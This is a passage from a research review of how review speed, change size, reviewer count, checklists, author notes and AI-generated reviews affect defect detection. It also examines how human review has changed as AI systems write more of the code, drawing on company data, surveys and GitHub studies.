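| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Fully reviewed components did significantly better only in Qt 5.1.0. But in the regressions, review coverage mattered in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, not in Qt 5.1.0. The large gap in Qt 5.1.0 may come from other differences, such as the number of occasional contributors, which was the strongest predictor in that release.

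### A replication with and without review measures

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, extended the analysis to reviewers' expertise and concluded that coverage, participation and expertise were all linked to software quality. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, tried to reproduce these results with the original Qt data, then applied the same method to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. Chrome requires review of every change, and because most of its developers work for Google, it extends the evidence beyond volunteer projects.

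They fitted each model with and without the review measures. The fit in the table is the adjusted share of the variation in defects that the model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last column gives the result for "rushed reviews", which were completed faster than 200 lines an hour.

| Release | Fit with review measures | Fit without them | Link between rushed reviews and defects |
|---|---|---|---|
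| Qt 5.0 | 0.62 | 0.61 | not significant |
| Qt 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | not significant |
| Chrome 39 | 0.61 | 0.60 | not significant |
| Chrome 40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | p < 0.001 |
| Chrome 41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | not significant |
| Chrome 42 | 0.59 | 0.59 | p < 0.01 |
| Chrome 43 | 0.51 | 0.49 | p < 0.05 |
| Chrome 44 | 0.53 | 0.53 | not significant |

Removing all the review measures from the model worsened its fit by at most 0.02. A component's earlier defects, number of authors and amount of code changed predicted later defects much better than the review measures did, though not in every release.

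The two teams disagree most clearly about rushed reviews in Qt 5.1. The 2016 model showed a strong link (p < 0.001), but it disappeared when Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis. They still describe rushed reviews as one of the most influential measures in that release, which is not entirely consistent with their result. For Chrome, they published the strength of each link but not its direction, so even the three significant results do not establish that rushed reviews went with more defects.

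Krutauz and colleagues blame the instability on overlap between the measures. A busy component tends to have many authors, many earlier defects and many reviews of every kind. When two measures are closely correlated, researchers normally drop one, and which one they drop can determine which of the remaining measures appear to matter. Krutauz and colleagues discussed their results with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

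To avoid choosing, they also fitted Bayesian networks, which map how each measure depends on the others instead of treating them as separate causes of defects. In these networks, no review measure was directly connected to later defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more defects.

Hurried reading may still do harm that the model misses. Suppose a rushed review lets a defect through in January and a developer fixes it in March, before the release. The model counts that defect as an earlier defect. If it then compares only components with equal numbers of earlier defects, it removes part of the harm it is meant to detect. The networks also recorded rushed reviews at only two levels, because more than half of the components had none. Each component also combines many reviews, so one careless approval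 can easily go unnoticed in the total.

### Most findings are not malfunctions

A limit based on counting defects also depends on which defects reviewers find. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. Of these findings, 75 percent did not affect the software's visible behaviour but concerned what they call evolvability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and modify.

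Earlier results were similar. In the Lucent inspections described by Porter and colleagues, the share was 77 percent, not counting issues that needed no change. Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite a report by O'Neill, based on more than 3,000 inspections, in which the share was 85 percent, though they warn that it describes its methods only vaguely.

These shares cover only the problems reviewers found. If unclear names are easier to spot than logic errors, reviewers will report more of them even in code where both are equally common.

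The findings can still be valuable. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same job, one better structured than the other. Adding a feature took 28 percent longer in the poorly structured system, and fixing an error took 36 percent longer. The benefit depends on how long people will keep working on the code, and is small for a program that nobody will modify again.

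The difficulty with a speed limit is that hurrying may affect the two kinds of finding differently. The table compares three hypothetical reviews of the same change.

| Invented review | Functional defects found | Evolvability problems found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Fast, with less attention to logic | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Fast, with less attention to style | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The reviewer who neglected logic found more issues in total than the one who neglected style, but only half as many functional defects. A limit based on total issues found will be too lax for catching functional defects if most hurried reviewers neglect logic, and too strict if they mainly skip comments on style.

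This affects the evidence for the popular limits. SmartBear's count at Cisco included changes for readability, and the decline at JPL was clearest for minor defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that developers following the Personal Software Process guide count a defect every time they change the program, so Paulk's course data may include some changes that only made code clearer. The jEdit experiment avoids this problem because Baum and colleagues asked only for functional defects.

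A study that counted only functional defects would find very few in a typical patch. If a quarter of the issues in Rigby's projects were functional defects, reviewers would find one functional defect every two to four reviews. Researchers would need either thousands of reviews with reliable reading times or planted defects to compare fast and slow reading.

### Smaller changes need the same reading time per line

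Splitting work into smaller changes addresses the limit on size but not the one on speed. At 200 lines an hour, a 640-line feature takes 3.2 hours to read, whether it arrives in one piece or as twenty patches of 32 lines. With smaller patches, the reviewer can take breaks, and fewer files come at the end of a list, where the reviewer may neglect them. But a reviewer who gives each patch two minutes finishes the feature in 40 minutes, at 960 lines an hour.

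A small change also doesn't ensure that reviewers find its defects. In the jEdit experiment, developers read the 31-line change at 219 lines an hour, close to the old limit, and still missed 41 percent of the defects. Rahman and colleagues' 2026 study found no advantage for the smallest pull requests either, although its measure of missed defects was crude.

The old size limits therefore matter little for the typical human-written patch in these projects, but the speed limit remains untested. Small patches may be easy enough to understand that people can safely read them faster than 200 lines an hour. The observational studies cannot confirm this, because they never measured reading time. A reviewer who approves a 32-line patch after reading it for one minute has read at 1,920 lines an hour, but if the patch had been waiting since the morning, the review would not count as hasty by McIntosh's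 measure.

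## What happens when people review AI-written code?

No published study appears to have measured what share of the defects in AI-written code human reviewers find. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have instead counted pull requests, lines, comments, approvals, hours to merge and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). These counts leave little doubt that reviewers face more code, and at one company people commented on a much smaller share of it. It is unknown whether reviewers also miss a larger share of the defects.

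### An experiment with planted defects but no score

The closest study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), planted defects but did not count how many the reviewers found. It tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code before AI coding assistants became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain differences in how they read it.

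Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. They spent about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, longer on one complex 25-line passage. On the illustrative curve from earlier sections, that much extra time would raise detection from 50 percent to 67 percent. However, the distance their eyes jumped between points, which gets shorter when people read closely, did not change. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label made people spend more time on the code without making them more thorough.

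The researchers chose not to assess performance, though they could have counted the planted faults that participants reported in their review comments. Participants had at most 10 minutes per file, so even those who used all of it read at about 460 lines an hour. Because humans wrote the code, the experiment can only show how people react to the label, not how well they find the mistakes that AI systems make.

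### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of how AI-written code affects review comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

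Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The reviewers' workload depended on total output, whatever caused the increase.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, still far below the old size limits. At 200 lines an hour, 61 lines take 18 minutes to read. The review burden came mainly from the number of pull requests. If every pull request had been of median size and one person had read each at 200 lines an hour, a developer's monthly output would have taken 3.7 hours to review in early 2025 and 13.5 hours in April 2026. The real figures were probably higher, because a few very large pull requests can raise the average far above the median.

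The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The table converts these shares into numbers of pull requests, with the early 2025 total set to 100.

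| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout. People therefore approved almost all of the extra pull requests without comment or did not review them at all, and the number without human review grew ninefold. The share of pull requests covered by AI review tools rose from 19 to 84 percent, and towards the end the company began approving some changes automatically.

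Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the table does not show how much attention they paid. Some of He and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers took more care with AI-authored changes. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9 percent more human comments than the same developer's other pull requests that month, and took 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging. The 20 percent is a difference in elapsed time, which can include time when nobody was reading the code.

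### Why steady revert rates are weak evidence

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests after the increase in volume. If reviewers had started to miss many more defects, one might expect developers to undo more changes. But the revert rate depends on three quantities, and effectiveness is only one of them:

revert rate = share of changes with a defect × (1 − effectiveness) × share of missed defects that lead to a revert

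The next table shows three invented situations with the same revert rate. For simplicity, each defective change has one defect.

| Invented case, 1,000 changes | Defective changes | Caught in review | Missed | Reverted | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| Fewer defects, weaker review | 125 | 25 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Same defects, weaker review, fewer reverts | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20 | 20% |

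In the second case, the AI system writes cleaner code, which hides the decline in review. In the third, developers fix more of the missed defects with a new change instead of reverting the old one, which is plausible when an AI system can write the fix in minutes. Some defects also go unnoticed for months and can't lead to a revert until someone finds them.

He and colleagues counted the pull requests that undo earlier work but did not trace how often each kind of change was later undone. They found that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The faster growth in bug fixes could mean that more defects were getting through or that developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, and the records don't show which. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug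 fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is a weak test, because a colleague may have made the fix or the defect may have surfaced later.

The merge rate is even less informative, because a high rate could mean good code or lenient review. He and colleagues call the rate essentially flat, but it fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose by two thirds, from 9 to 15 percent. Reviewers may have rejected more changes, or authors may have abandoned more.

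He and colleagues interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage. Even if the company caught as many defects as before, its AI review tools might have caught them, rather than the people who approved the code without comment.

### What reviewers report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports developers describing similar pressure at a large multinational software company. The researchers interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads, then surveyed others in July and August 2026. They kept 2,590 responses, from about 9 percent of the people they had emailed. Each question went to only some respondents. Of those asked whether keeping up with review volume had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 56 percent said it had become harder and 22 percent said easier. The table gives some of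 the other answers.

| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
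| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

The survey relies on respondents' memories, and people who feel overloaded may have been more likely to answer. It also covers only defects that reviewers noticed, so if hurried reviewers miss more of the subtle errors, they will report fewer of them.

None of the four measures of AI use and exposure that the researchers tested was linked to less difficulty keeping up with reviewing. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not (r = 0.16), most likely because people with too much to review turn to AI for help. The comparison therefore shows only that people who use the tools are still overloaded, not that the tools add to the burden.

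Seventy-eight percent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said it had made them faster. However, reviewers who never learn which defects they missed have little basis for judging whether they now miss fewer. In a controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI-generated reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious issues they found.

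Reviewers may also be looking for different things. Seventy-one percent said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and some interviewees left low-level errors to AI tools. If many reviewers do this, people could find a smaller share of coding errors even if they read as slowly as before.

### How often people review AI-written pull requests

Public GitHub projects provide much larger samples, but many reviews there go unrecorded. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI coding agents, programs that write and submit changes with limited supervision. Of these pull requests, 61 percent had no recorded review, and only 16 percent had any visible human participation.

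This looks like neglect until one compares it with human-written pull requests. In the projects that had both kinds, people took part in 30 percent of the reviews of agents' pull requests and 31 percent of those written by people, counting pull requests with no review in both totals. What people did in those reviews differed more:

| Same repositories | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
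| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any visible human participation | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people, among those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that gave an AI agent instructions | 26% | 2% |
| Other human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The last row, calculated from the study's totals, excludes instructions to agents and automated systems. It still includes remarks such as "done" and "thanks", so it overstates how much people discussed the code. Agents' pull requests received about 40 percent fewer of these comments, but the study did not adjust for size or difficulty. Duma and colleagues also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it. At He and colleagues' company, that rule would have counted about half of all pull requests as having no human review even though a person had approved them.

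Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the changes was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Someone reviewing code they asked an agent to write knows what the code should do but may never have thought through how it works. The older studies have no equivalent of this reviewer, who is neither the code's author nor a colleague seeing it for the first time.

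Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, which matches the share for human-written pull requests. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The two findings are compatible because a project can require human review of every change even as each reviewer looks less closely.

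Findings on other measures also conflict. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of merged pull requests written by people together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. In contrast, He and colleagues found no difference in rounds. The amount of review also varies by agent. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests by GitHub's Copilot received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those by Devin and Codex typically received one or two.

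In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human comments per line had fallen in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. Like defect density, this measure can fall even if people read every line as carefully as before.

### Should AI-written code have different limits?

No study has measured how review speed or change size affects how many defects people find in AI-written code, so there is no basis for recommending a separate review rate, in lines per hour, for it. But AI-written code may differ from human-written code in ways that would justify reading it more slowly or more quickly.

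#### Authors who can't explain the code

An author who understands a change can answer questions that would take a reviewer a long time to work out alone. Fagan's inspection teams included the programmer who wrote the code. In the *Level Up!* survey, reviewers more often reported that authors could not explain a change, and one interviewee described authors who left the AI's output as it was. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

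But written explanations may have improved, as respondents said that descriptions now lacked context less often. They reported no clear change in how often they were missing the reasoning they needed. The prompt given to the AI can also help. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown with the labelled code, either to check what the code was supposed to do or to understand it. The evidence favours allowing more time when nobody can explain the code, but no study has measured how much more.

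#### Uniform style and plausible mistakes

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes AI-written code as more uniform and repetitive than human-written code. Familiar patterns are quick to read, which could justify faster review, but they could also make a wrong line harder to notice because it resembles the correct lines around it. No experiment has compared how well reviewers detect defects in uniform and varied code, so the net effect is unknown.

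Reviewers have also lost some clues about which code needs close checking. One interviewee in *Level Up!* used to check code less rigorously if it came from a colleague whose code usually worked. Now he checks every change as closely as he would an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the colleague wrote or checked. Another recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it. These accounts support the idea that plausible-looking mistakes get past reviewers, but people make such mistakes too, and the interviews cannot show whether AI-written or human-written code has more of them.

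#### More or fewer lines for the same function

If an AI system uses 130 lines where a person would use 100, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour needs 39 minutes instead of 30. A limit in lines per hour may be too strict if the extra lines are repetitive and easy to skim, or too lax if the AI-written version is shorter and denser.

Agarwal and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether AI agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's. The 2025 comparison of AI-generated and human-written code describes the AI code as more concise, although it tested older models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, reports that code duplication has risen since AI tools became common, based on data from the software company GitClear. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request had 66 lines if AI-authored and 41 otherwise, but the larger ones may have done more.

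#### Different defects

Many kinds of defect seem to occur in both AI-written and human-written code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that functional and stability errors were the most common types in the studies it covers. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that no class of security weakness was significantly more common in agents' pull requests overall than in human-written ones. Passwords and other credentials written into the code appeared in 0.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.2 percent of human-written ones, but in 3.3 percent of Claude Code's.

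How many defects there are, and what happens to those that reviewers miss, may matter more for a speed limit than their type. In McCann's cost model from the Lockheed Martin project, the best speed depends on both:

best preparation rate ∝ 1 ÷ √(defects per line × extra cost of each missed defect)

If AI-written code had half as many defects per line, the best review rate in McCann's example would rise from 91 lines per labour-hour to 129. If each missed defect instead took twice as much extra time to find and fix later, the best rate would fall to about 65. That extra time is plausible when AI also writes the tests. *Vibe Coding* reports that AI-written tests can run and pass but detect faults less well than tests written by people, although part of its evidence comes from companies that sell code-checking tools. These rates are only illustrations, because the evidence behind McCann's model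 is weak.

#### Trust in AI

Most of the 32 participants in Khojah and colleagues' study said they applied the same standards to all code, but 12 said they looked for different things in code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. One test manager said he paid little attention to the labelled code unless he had time to spare.

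Trust can therefore change what people find without changing how fast they read, so a speed limit would not correct for it. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the change. That would be a poor strategy if the tests were also AI-written and missed the same mistakes.

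#### Code outside the change

An agent may write a function that duplicates one already in the project, and a reviewer who reads only the change can't see the duplication. In *Level Up!*, 39 percent of respondents said they now saw code repeating existing functionality more often than before, and 26 percent said they saw it less often. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) matched the names in 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests against the rest of each project, and found that 6.5 percent of the comments named something outside the change. In one example, a reviewer pointed out a more suitable function in an untouched file. The odds of a comment naming code outside the change were 1.35 times as high in a project with ten times as many code files. If the rate were 6.5 percent in a project of 300 files, it would be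 about 8.6 percent in one of 3,000.

Reviewers of human-written pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two. The study can't show how often reviewers overlooked a connection, because its method misses many references and reviewers comment only on connections they notice. The results don't support a stricter limit for agents' code in particular, but they suggest that reviewing a change of a given size takes more outside knowledge in a larger project, whoever wrote the change. A reviewer who spends 18 minutes on a 61-line change keeps to about 200 lines an hour, whether or not they check for an existing function that does the same job.

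## What helps reviewers find more without reading more slowly?

Adding a second reviewer is the best-supported remedy, although it takes as many hours as having one person read at half the speed. Researchers have also studied smaller code changes, checklists, notes from the author and AI-generated reviews. None of these has clearly helped reviewers find a larger share of the defects, but most of the experiments were too small to rule out a useful gain.

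### More reviewers

Laitenberger and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of finding a given defect, and they work independently. The probability that at least one of k reviewers finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that all of them miss it. The table uses p = 0.4.

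| Reviewers | Share of defects found | Gain from the last reviewer | Found defects that more than one reviewer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points | none |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points | 25% |
| 3 | 78% | 14 points | 45% |
| 4 | 87% | 9 points | 60% |

On the illustrative curve from earlier sections, someone reading r lines an hour misses a share 2^(−200/r) of the defects. If two identical readers work at that speed, the share that both miss is:

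2^(−200/r) × 2^(−200/r) = 2^(−200/(r/2))

Two people each reading at 200 lines an hour find 75 percent of the defects, the same share as one person reading at 100. Either way, a thousand lines take 10 person-hours. If reviewers were interchangeable, the only advantage of adding a second one would be finishing sooner.

Any further gain must come from differences between the reviewers. Suppose two people each find 10 of the 20 defects in a change. If they find the same 10, the second person adds nothing. If they work independently, they find about 15 between them, and if their lists don't overlap, they find all 20.

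Adding a second reviewer may be a better use of the extra hours than having one reviewer read more slowly. In Paulk's regression on the course data, slowing from 200 lines an hour to 100 raises effectiveness by 10 to 20 percentage points. An independent second reviewer would raise it by 25 points, from 50 percent to 75. But reviewers are never fully independent, because some defects are hard for everyone to find.

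Reviewers can also deliberately read in different orders, for example by starting at opposite ends of the file list. In the file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 61 percent of participants found the discount error when it was in the first file, and 36 percent found it when it was in the last. At those rates, if two independent reviewers both start at the top, the chance that at least one finds the error is 85 percent in the first file and 59 percent in the last. If they start at opposite ends, the chance is 75 percent in either position. The average barely changes, but the error is more likely to be found in the last file.

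### Team size at Lucent

Porter and colleagues tested team size in their 88 inspections at Lucent. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team and drew most of them from a pool of 11 developers. Some pieces of code went to two separate teams.

Teams of two and four found about the same number of defects per thousand lines, but single reviewers found fewer. Porter and colleagues dropped single-session inspections with one reviewer after seven of them because they were so ineffective. Team size was not significant in their later model of the same inspections, but that is not good evidence that one reviewer does as well as two.

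The lack of difference between two and four reviewers is harder to explain. With p = 0.4, the formula predicts that four reviewers find 36 percent more defects than two. In the typical inspection at Lucent, no defect appeared on more than one reviewer's list, so extra reviewers should have helped even more.

Porter and colleagues investigated why the larger teams' advantage had disappeared. Reviewers on larger teams each found as many defects as those on smaller teams, and their meetings turned up about as many new ones. However, the larger teams rejected more of the issues reviewers brought to the meeting, and some of those may have been real defects.

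Chance is another plausible explanation. The inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or about 4 in a typical 300-line piece of code, so a 36 percent gain would be only 1.3 more defects per inspection. Two reviewers did 26 of the single-session inspections and four reviewers did 13. By a rough calculation, random variation in the number of defects found would hide a gain of that size nearly half the time, even if every piece of code were equally good. Porter and colleagues' simulations had suggested that the experiment could detect small differences, but those simulations assumed 16 to 32 defects in each piece of code.

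Adding a second reviewer is therefore easier to justify than going from two to four. Inspections with four reviewers took significantly more effort, and Porter and colleagues suggested that the organisation could cut its usual team from four reviewers to two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams did not change the number of defects found.

### Splitting unrelated edits

A change that mixes unrelated edits makes the reviewer work out which lines belong together. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues tested whether separating the edits helps. They gave 28 developers and students a change of about 100 lines to a small arcade game, with three planted defects. The change added new behaviour for one enemy and reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half received the whole change in one pull request, and the other half received it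 split into two.

| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found | 20 of 42 (48%) | 17 of 42 (40%) | p = 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | p = 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | p = 0.4 |
| Average review time (minutes) | 14.2 | 13.4 | p = 0.66 |

Splitting the change reduced false alarms but did not help participants find more defects. In one false alarm, a participant claimed that only one class used a method, when others used it too. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes, so the reduction in false alarms is uncertain.

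The result for defects is even more uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval from 26 percentage points in favour of the mixed pull request to 12 points in favour of the separate ones. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim with 18 students, participants did better on review tasks when the changes were split, and took about the same time.

Neither result shows whether to divide a 1,000-line feature into ten parts. Di Biase and colleagues separated two unrelated edits in a change that was already small. Dividing a single large edit is riskier because a reviewer may need to compare the parts.

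### Checklists and guided reading

A checklist gives reviewers questions to answer about the code, so they look for types of defect they might otherwise forget. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) describes three weaknesses of checklists. Many questions, such as whether the code is correct, are too general to help. Reviewers often don't know whether to read the code once for each question or answer all the questions at the end. Checklists are based on past defects, so reviewers may overlook new kinds. The usual advice is to keep a checklist to one page of about 25 precise questions.

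Akinola and Osofisan gave 20 final-year computing students a 156-line Java program with 18 planted errors. Ten used a checklist and ten did not.

| Average per student | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 46% | 33% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 59 | 42 |
| Errors found per hour | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| False alarms | 3.0 | 2.9 |

They combined the students into notional teams of one to four and report no significant difference between those with and without a checklist. But an ordinary t-test on the 20 individual scores in their data shows that the students without a checklist did significantly better (p ≈ 0.005).

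Those students also spent more time reading. On the illustrative curve, someone who finds 46 percent of the errors in 59 minutes would find 35 percent in 42 minutes, close to what the checklist group achieved. The checklist may have led students to stop once they had answered its questions, rather than making them worse at spotting errors. This was the students' first inspection, and six of the errors were in syntax or semantics, so experienced reviewers might respond differently.

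Checklists could also have reviewers look for different things. Akinola and Osofisan cite Parnas and Weiss's argument that inspections would work better if each reviewer had a distinct responsibility and a method suited to it. By the reasoning about independent reviewers, one person who checks the data handling and another who checks the calculations should overlap less than two who both look for everything. But nobody may look for defects that fall outside both assignments. Reviewers in the Lucent experiment had no checklists or separate responsibilities. Porter and colleagues concluded that better techniques for finding defects were more likely to improve inspections than new ways of organising teams.

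The order of reading may matter too. In an eye-tracking study by Uwano and colleagues, reviewers who spent less time scanning the whole program first took longer to find defects. Sharif and colleagues repeated the study and found a similar result. Reviewers chose how long to scan, so the result may only reflect that skilled readers scan more. Still, scanning first takes little effort, and it suits code whose parts a reviewer has to understand together.

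A tool can also direct reviewers to code outside the change. Hanam and colleagues tested one that shows which other parts of a program a change affects. The 11 practitioners and students in the study reviewed faster and found more bugs with the tool than without it. They completed only 22 reviews, but the idea deserves a larger test because it targets defects that reading the changed lines more slowly would not reveal.

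### Notes from the author

Some authors annotate a change before review, explaining which files to read first and why they made each edit. In a passage Conley quotes from SmartBear's book, Jason Cohen argues that writing these notes makes authors rethink the code and find most of the defects themselves.

According to Conley, reviewers in the Cisco study never found more than 30 defects per thousand lines in changes with at least one note from the author, and most often they found none. In changes without notes, defect density varied widely.

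A low density of found defects is a good sign only if there were few defects left to find. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical, because people are less inclined to question a decision that someone has already defended. The table shows how having few defects left and having less critical reviewers can lead to the same record.

| Invented change with 10 defects | Author fixes while writing notes | Reviewer finds | Remain in the code |
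|---|---|---|---|
| Notes make the author check the code | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Notes make the reviewer less critical | 0 | 3 | 7 |

SmartBear defended the first explanation by noting that reviewers of annotated changes often asked questions or started discussions about other lines. This shows that they were still reading, but we can't tell from it what they missed. Conley wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which the study did not report.

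Change size could also explain the pattern. One defect in a change of 33 lines or fewer gives a density above 30 per thousand lines, so every annotated change in which reviewers found a defect must have been longer than 33 lines. If authors mostly annotated long changes, that group would lack the highest densities even if the notes had no effect. Careful authors may also be more likely to write notes.

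It is also unclear what the authors at Cisco were asked to do. Jack Ganssle, who reviewed the book for Dr. Dobb's, could not tell how annotating differed from writing decent comments, though he agreed that explaining code to someone else helps authors find their own mistakes. If an AI system wrote the notes and the author did not check them, most of that benefit would disappear, but any persuasive effect on the reviewer would remain.

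Experimenters could separate the explanations by planting defects after the author has finished the notes. The author would have no chance to fix these defects, so any difference in how many of them reviewers find with and without the notes would come from the notes' effect on reading.

### AI-generated reviews

Automated review might help reviewers by taking over routine matters, even if it found no serious defects. Only 13 percent of the issues that Lucent's reviewers wrote down during preparation were true defects. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or maintenance. Porter and colleagues suggested leaving much of this to automated tools or coding standards.

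Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when reviewers start from an AI-generated review. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. Most of these concerned maintainability, and the others were functional defects. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a review by GPT-4 in another third, and started from a review listing every planted problem in the rest. The researchers had written this complete review themselves but told participants it was generated automatically.

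| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time (average minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started with GPT-4's review reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They also took longer on average, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even a complete and correct review did not save time, probably because developers still had to read and check each comment.

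GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42 percent of the planted problems. Developers given those reviews raised the total to only 50 percent, the same share they found when working alone. If they had found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71 percent. They kept 89 percent of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged.

The experiment was small, with a rough 95 percent interval of 33 to 66 percent for the share of problems found with GPT-4's help. A moderate gain is possible, but a gain as large as an independent second reader would provide is unlikely. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), starting from an AI review is counterproductive because reviewers overlook problems elsewhere in the code. The figures support a weaker conclusion because the share of planted problems found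 did not fall.

Existing review comments can also direct reviewers' attention. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which seeing them helped people find particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

GPT-4 is far behind the models available in 2026, so its score is a poor guide to what current AI reviewers catch. The change in the developers' behaviour may persist with newer models. If a newer model finds 80 percent of the defects, a person who finds half of the rest raises the total to 90 percent. A person who finds only a seventh of the rest, roughly what the developers added to GPT-4's reviews, raises it to 83 percent. The team still catches more defects than before, but almost all of the improvement comes from the AI system, and the person provides little protection against the defects it misses.

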